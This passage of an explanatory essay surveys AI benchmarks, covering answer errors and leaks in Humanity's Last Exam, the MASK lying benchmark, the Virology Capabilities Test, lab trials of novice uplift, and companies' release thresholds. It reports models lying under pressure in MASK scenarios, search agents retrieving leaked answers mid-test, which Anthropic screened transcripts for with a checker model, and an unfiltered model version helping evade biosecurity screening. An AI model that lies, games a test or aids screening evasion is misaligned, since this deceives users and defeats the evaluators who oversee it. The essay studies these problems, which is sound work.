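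| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026 leaderboard) | 55.5% | | Artificial Analysis |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because the testers used different graders and sometimes different questions. One tester's score for the same model can also change over time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Claude Fable 5 at 53 percent, more than 7 points ahead of the next model. That score partly reflects the older Claude Opus 4.8, to which the system passed 9 percent of the questions.

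At launch, "Humanity's Last Exam" called it plausible that models would exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025. Zoom says its system did so on 29 December, using tools. The paper tested models without tools, and by that standard the forecast was a few months early. Google reported 37.5 percent without tools for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent the following April. The forecast was still good, given that the best model at launch scored below 10 percent.

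How much a model that scores 55 percent can still improve its score depends on how many of the official answers are right.

### The disputed answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature-search agent and human experts, and found that 29 ± 3.7 percent of the official answers conflicted with published research.

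Its best-known example is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. They have produced only a handful of atoms, which decay in about a millisecond, so for practically all of 2002 there was none on Earth. Calculations also suggest that oganesson would be a fairly reactive solid at room temperature, not an unreactive gas. The question could be defended as a riddle, since oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table and the date is a hint, but a model that gives the sensible answer, radon, gets no credit.

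FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump the models and a rule that let reviewers skip checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes. The incentive is a serious problem even if every contributor is honest, because when the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and nearly all of those 3,500 passed as separate questions, they would make up about 27 percent of the 13,000 that reached human reviewers. The 5 percent is invented, and some attempts were probably repeats of the same question, but the example shows how the filter can multiply a modest error rate. Expert reviewers then have to catch the errors, which is hard to do in five minutes.

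The exam's organisers rechecked questions in these subjects and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rises to 25 percent, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the apparent conflict between the two audits therefore comes from how disputed answers are counted. Neither figure is strictly an error rate, because dissenting experts and published papers can both be wrong.

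Biology, medicine and chemistry together make up about 18 percent of the exam, or 450 questions. The effect on the total score is then:

- at 18 percent disputed, 0.18 × 18 = 3.2 points;
- at 25 percent, 0.18 × 25 = 4.5 points;
- at 29 percent, 0.18 × 29 = 5.2 points.

Even if every other subject were free of errors, which is unlikely, about 3 to 5 points of the total would be in doubt. That is more than GPT-4o's entire score. Errors matter less when comparing two models at 55 percent, because both usually lose the same question when its listed answer is wrong. They matter again as scores approach the top, where a model could gain the last few points only by guessing or memorising wrong answers.

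### Attempts to repair the exam

FutureHouse released the 149 questions that passed its checks as a Bio/Chem Gold subset, which is useful for testing scientific models but leaves out most of the exam. The organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting as people report problems. It will have fewer errors, but scores from different months may refer to different questions.

The most extensive outside revision comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen team also builds models that take the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and repaired another 1,143. Another copy of the paper gives 641 and 1,170, but both pairs total 1,811, leaving 689 questions neither accepted nor repaired. Some repairs may have been minor, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the answers are false. But the reviewers accepted only about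 27 percent of the questions unchanged, so they evidently found problems well beyond chemistry and biology.

CAIS and Scale AI have since produced a shorter version of the exam, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, they cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities and kept 1,000, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis now gives HLE-Diamond a 10 percent weight in its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, and lists the full exam among its legacy evaluations.

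Scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with scores on Artificial Analysis's version of the full exam, because HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, which Artificial Analysis had left out. A model that cannot read images gets only the text of these questions, and the grader still counts them, so it cannot score above 72.8 percent unless it guesses some of the answers correctly.

### Public questions and online answers

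All 2,500 questions in the main set are public, along with their answers, although some press reports say that the organisers keep most of the exam secret. The questions can therefore end up in training data, so the *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately. The held-out set could reveal that a model has memorised the public questions, but only if someone tests the model on both sets and publishes the difference. The paper's main results and the leaderboard scores above are for the public questions.

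Models with web access can also find the answers during the test. Han and colleagues at Scale AI studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), using HLE and two other question sets. For about 3 percent of questions, search agents found the dataset, with its answers, on the file-sharing site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score (0.03 × 15 = 0.45). But the answers may also be on other sites, which the agents could still reach.

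Anthropic took more precautions with Claude Mythos Preview. It blocked sources known to discuss the exam and used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, to check every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. Tools still added 7.9 points. Most of that gain probably came from legitimate research and calculation, though the check depends on Opus 4.6 recognising leaked answers.

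### What a closed-answer exam can show

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) said the exam was meant to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark with such broad coverage, a narrower claim than the name suggests. The *Nature* version drops even this claim. Its abstract still introduces the exam by its full name but calls it only "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark", and the main text uses the initials HLE, mentioning the full name only as the original one. The change was sensible because no exam is likely to be the last, and the organisers have since made two further versions of this one.

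A more important objection is that research differs from answering questions whose answers someone already knows. Kevin Zhou, a physicist and contributor, made this point to the *New York Times* when the exam came out. The authors agree, writing that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed, verifiable questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They hope the exam will push others towards more open-ended tests.

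A middling score on HLE is also weak evidence that a model cannot do research. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a result far beyond anything an exam could ask for. The best tool-free HLE scores earlier that year were still in the fifties. The comparison is loose because the proof came later than those scores, but a model can evidently do original mathematics without first mastering specialist questions such as the one on hummingbird tendons.

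Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, testing models on tasks that almost anyone can do. It has 544 prompts, in groups of four closely related tasks. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose tasks that are simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail.

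Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right. When a model had to succeed four times out of four, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. This is close to the 88.5 percent (0.97⁴) expected from a model that is right 97 percent of the time with independent errors, though Kelly and colleagues present it as a hidden lack of reliability. The drop still matters in practice, because someone who relies on a model for a routine task needs it to work every time. Most of the wrong answers, 73 percent, came from problems with visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Google has published only about a fifth of the prompts, so this test is better protected against memorisation than HLE's public questions are.

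## The honesty and virology tests of 2025, and the use of benchmarks in policy

A model that answers a neutral question correctly can still give a false answer under pressure. Most truthfulness tests miss this because they use neutral questions, and CAIS's safetywashing research found that scores on one popular truthfulness test mainly follow general capability. In March 2025, CAIS and Scale AI released a benchmark for lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statements under pressure with the same model's statements without it.

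### How MASK measures lying

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has 1,500 scenarios, 500 of them private. Each concerns a fact that anyone can check, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). A scenario about that fact could run like this:

1. The tester asks the model three times, neutrally, whether the rate was above 5 percent, and adds two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
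2. In a separate conversation, the tester asks for a press statement on behalf of a politician who boasts of having all but ended poverty.
3. Another language model reads the replies and extracts what each one asserts about the poverty rate.
4. A program compares the results. Comparing the belief with the press statement measures honesty, and comparing it with the true figure measures accuracy.

MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it matches. A model that believes the rate was 3 percent and gives that figure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Refusals and non-committal replies count as evasion. If the neutral answers contradict one another, the model has no settled belief, so its statement doesn't count as a lie.

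Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. These four show the range:

| Model | Lies | Honest | Evasion or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The tiny Llama model lied least, mainly because it rarely gave a definite answer. MASK's honesty score is 100 percent minus the lying rate, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Small differences between models also mean little, because the automatic verdicts matched human labels in only 86.4 percent of a sample of 150.

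Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3 percent), while honesty fell (a rank correlation of −59.9 percent). Part of that fall comes from cases where small models had no belief to contradict. The honesty correlation weakened when the researchers left those cases out, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that runs each prompt ten times and counts even one lie against the model. These results are good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

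The paper reports tests of two remedies on Llama 2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percent for the 7B version and 8.8 percent for the 13B version. Training each model to produce internal activations closer to those it has when told to be honest raised the score by 6.6 percent for the 7B version and 13.1 percent for the 13B version. Both models already lied less than most, so it is unclear how much either remedy would reduce lying in a model like Grok 2.

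One objection to MASK is that a model can mislead without saying anything false. The benchmark classes a deliberately misleading omission as evasion, the same as an open refusal. Ren and colleagues chose to test only for explicit falsehoods, which makes the verdicts easier to check but leaves out a common form of deception.

Some scenarios also resemble role-play, because the instructions give the model a persona. Ren and colleagues say they excluded obvious fiction. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to take it out of the persona and let it admit a false statement. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases, so it could evidently often tell that a statement was false. The scenarios imply an intent to deceive, but the test doesn't check whether the model had one. In the scenarios that request disinformation, the user already knows the text is false, so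 the "lie" is close to what would count as compliance with a harmful request in HarmBench.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio and CAIS released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong, whereas WMDP's biology questions are mostly about published science. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with doctorates wrote and validated the VCT's 322 questions, many of which include images. They aimed for questions that a web search could not answer. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott write in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that 57 virologists took part and that many questions came from problems in their own experiments.

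The usual format is multiple-response, in which test-takers must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect one, with no partial credit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the VCT and similar tests, describes lists of four to ten statements. A random guess is right about 6 percent of the time with four statements, which allow 16 possible selections, and less than 0.1 percent of the time with ten. Someone with an independent 80 percent chance of judging each statement correctly would get only 26 percent of six-statement questions right (0.8⁶).

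The expert baseline was 22.1 percent. Each virologist answered questions matched to their declared specialties, and Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. When compared with each virologist on only the questions that virologist had answered, o3 outscored 94 percent of them.

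The percentile is a rough measure because it depends on which questions the experts happened to receive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent overall and reached the 81st percentile, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. OpenAI's older o1 scored slightly lower overall, at about 35 percent, yet Hendrycks and Hiscott put it in the 89th percentile.

SecureBio hasn't openly published the questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, quotes Anthropic as saying that the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Open publication would give anyone access to dual-use advice and let the answers into training data, so there are good reasons to withhold the questions. But outsiders therefore cannot audit the answer key in the way that FutureHouse audited answers in Humanity's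 Last Exam.

Scores have risen since, but not very fast. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 percent in November 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for the OpenAI model released in July 2026, which was tested without the company's Codex software. In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* described mixed changes from earlier models across its biology tests, with no distinct step up. Scores can also understate a model's ability when it refuses to answer. On two related tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of questions.

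### Could a novice do the work?

Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful virological skill. They argue that only a few hundred people have come out of the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions use chatbots, so public access to such models raises the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. They want companies to filter these answers by default and lift the filter for vetted researchers. Their argument holds only if a chatbot's advice gives its user something close to a virologist's skill, which critics doubt.

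In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) judged the VCT much more informative than WMDP because it covers practical know-how. They thought a model that does badly on it probably adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret because the model may still fail to help in a real laboratory, where people need manual skill, equipment and materials. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the biological risk, and they called for physical trials.

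Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave ten people without a scientific background questions from the VCT and other tests, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the VCT the novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, compared with 22.2 percent for experts. Novices can therefore get expert-level answers from a model, at least when someone gives them a well-posed question, but the study did not test whether they could carry out an experiment.

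*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, carried out in a laboratory. One of its authors explains in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that o3's success against virologists had left open whether a novice could use such help to do physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

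Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

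This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that AI models' ability to beat virologists on the VCT did not give beginners a large advantage. The trial cannot rule out a moderate one, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had expected much more. In a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. They included 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

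*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, points to bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill as the cause of the weak result. The cause matters for what to expect from newer models, because better advice won't help beginners much if they lack manual skill. The researchers read the chat transcripts and notebooks from one task that begins with a choice of materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with 21 percent when all 56 are counted.

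That 41 percent may be too high for the rest of the group, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, some failures that looked like clumsiness probably began with a wrong answer from a model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio has a stake in its own test, but another trial could check its point about newer models.

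The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so a null result is weak evidence about people with some training. They are better able to describe a problem and spot a wrong reply, and may gain more from the kind of help the VCT measures.

### What the companies do with the scores

Some developers write a score on these tests into their rules for releasing a model. Others set a threshold in terms of what a model could help someone do, and treat test scores as part of the evidence for whether a model has reached it.

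xAI is the main example of a score in a rule. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the February version of its risk management framework, listed the VCT and WMDP's biology questions as possible measures, with 15 percent as an example threshold for the VCT. The best models had already reached 35.4 percent, so the company would presumably have had to meet such a limit through refusals and filters. After the VCT's release, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that xAI had added safeguards because of the paper. Hendrycks advises xAI, which may have made that response more likely.

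xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, covered malicious use and loss of control. For the second, it required a lying rate below 50 percent on MASK before release, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it. The limit was a loose one: among all the models in the MASK paper's full results, only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 lied more often than that. AI Lab Watch also objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems a bit too strong, since a model that lies readily would be harder to supervise, but a low lying rate in press statements and sales pitches is thin evidence that a model would not resist control.

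A week later xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a lying rate of 71.9 percent, as the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI reasoned that the score was not a serious concern because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be true, but a release limit has little effect if the company can waive it after seeing the score.

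xAI still uses the test in some form. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports deception on a modified version of MASK. The company also penalises lying during training, partly in settings designed to provoke it. This could make a model more honest in general or only in situations that look like the test, and a modified test makes it hard to compare the result with the original figures.

The other large developers define their thresholds by abilities instead of scores. According to Ho and Berg's summary of the 2025 frameworks, Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's first critical capability level all concern meaningful help to people with modest resources and a moderate scientific background. A model that reaches its developer's threshold requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's are called AI Safety Level 3, and it added them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.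 Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reported VCT results, Google DeepMind under the test's earlier name.

OpenAI now treats its leading models as having crossed its threshold for biological and chemical risk. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a multi-select virology troubleshooting test among the evaluations OpenAI uses to decide such ratings, along with tests of protocols and protein function. A single score matters less under this approach than it did under xAI's, but outsiders also find it harder to tell when a company has broken its own rule.

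### Governments and the case for public numbers

Phan, Gatti and colleagues offered Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. It is awkward to use for decisions about danger, because its organisers excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction and tied it to no particular threat. Zhang and colleagues included some of its questions in their biosecurity study. On these, novices with AI scored 27.8 percent, while the best model working alone scored 21.1 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to the interaction between person and model, but leaked answers could account for some of it. Some participants had found the questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting those data early.

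Government testers have also built their own tests, such as CAISI's private cyberattack requests. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with SecureBio to evaluate whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited public information. In this work the benchmark makers supply officials with expertise as well as published scores. According to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), its chemical and biological team shares its findings with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments.

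The main argument for public benchmarks is that, as Ho and Berg note, they are the only evaluations that people can easily compare across companies and over time. A company's private trial may be more realistic, but if the company withholds the scoring rubric, officials have little choice but to trust its conclusion. Benchmarks can also give early warning. Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate that building and testing good safeguards can take months, so a developer that waits for proof of harm will start too late. An imperfect proxy may be good enough for early warning, provided that people treat a rising score as a reason to investigate further.

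Critics worry that once a score has consequences, a company may train a model towards the test without making it any safer, as it could with HarmBench's public requests. The VCT's restricted access reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the developers who run the test have a reason to do well. Officials may also read "better than 94 percent of virologists" as a statement about who can make a virus. The laboratory trial shows how far apart a high test score and that ability could be in 2025.

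Selective reporting is the best documented of these problems. In June 2025 Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies have an incentive to test lightly, because a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay. A common benchmark helps only if every developer has to run it under the same conditions and publish the score.

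Outside testing before release addresses part of this. In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an early one without the filters normally applied to biological requests. SecureBio found that this version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the filters.
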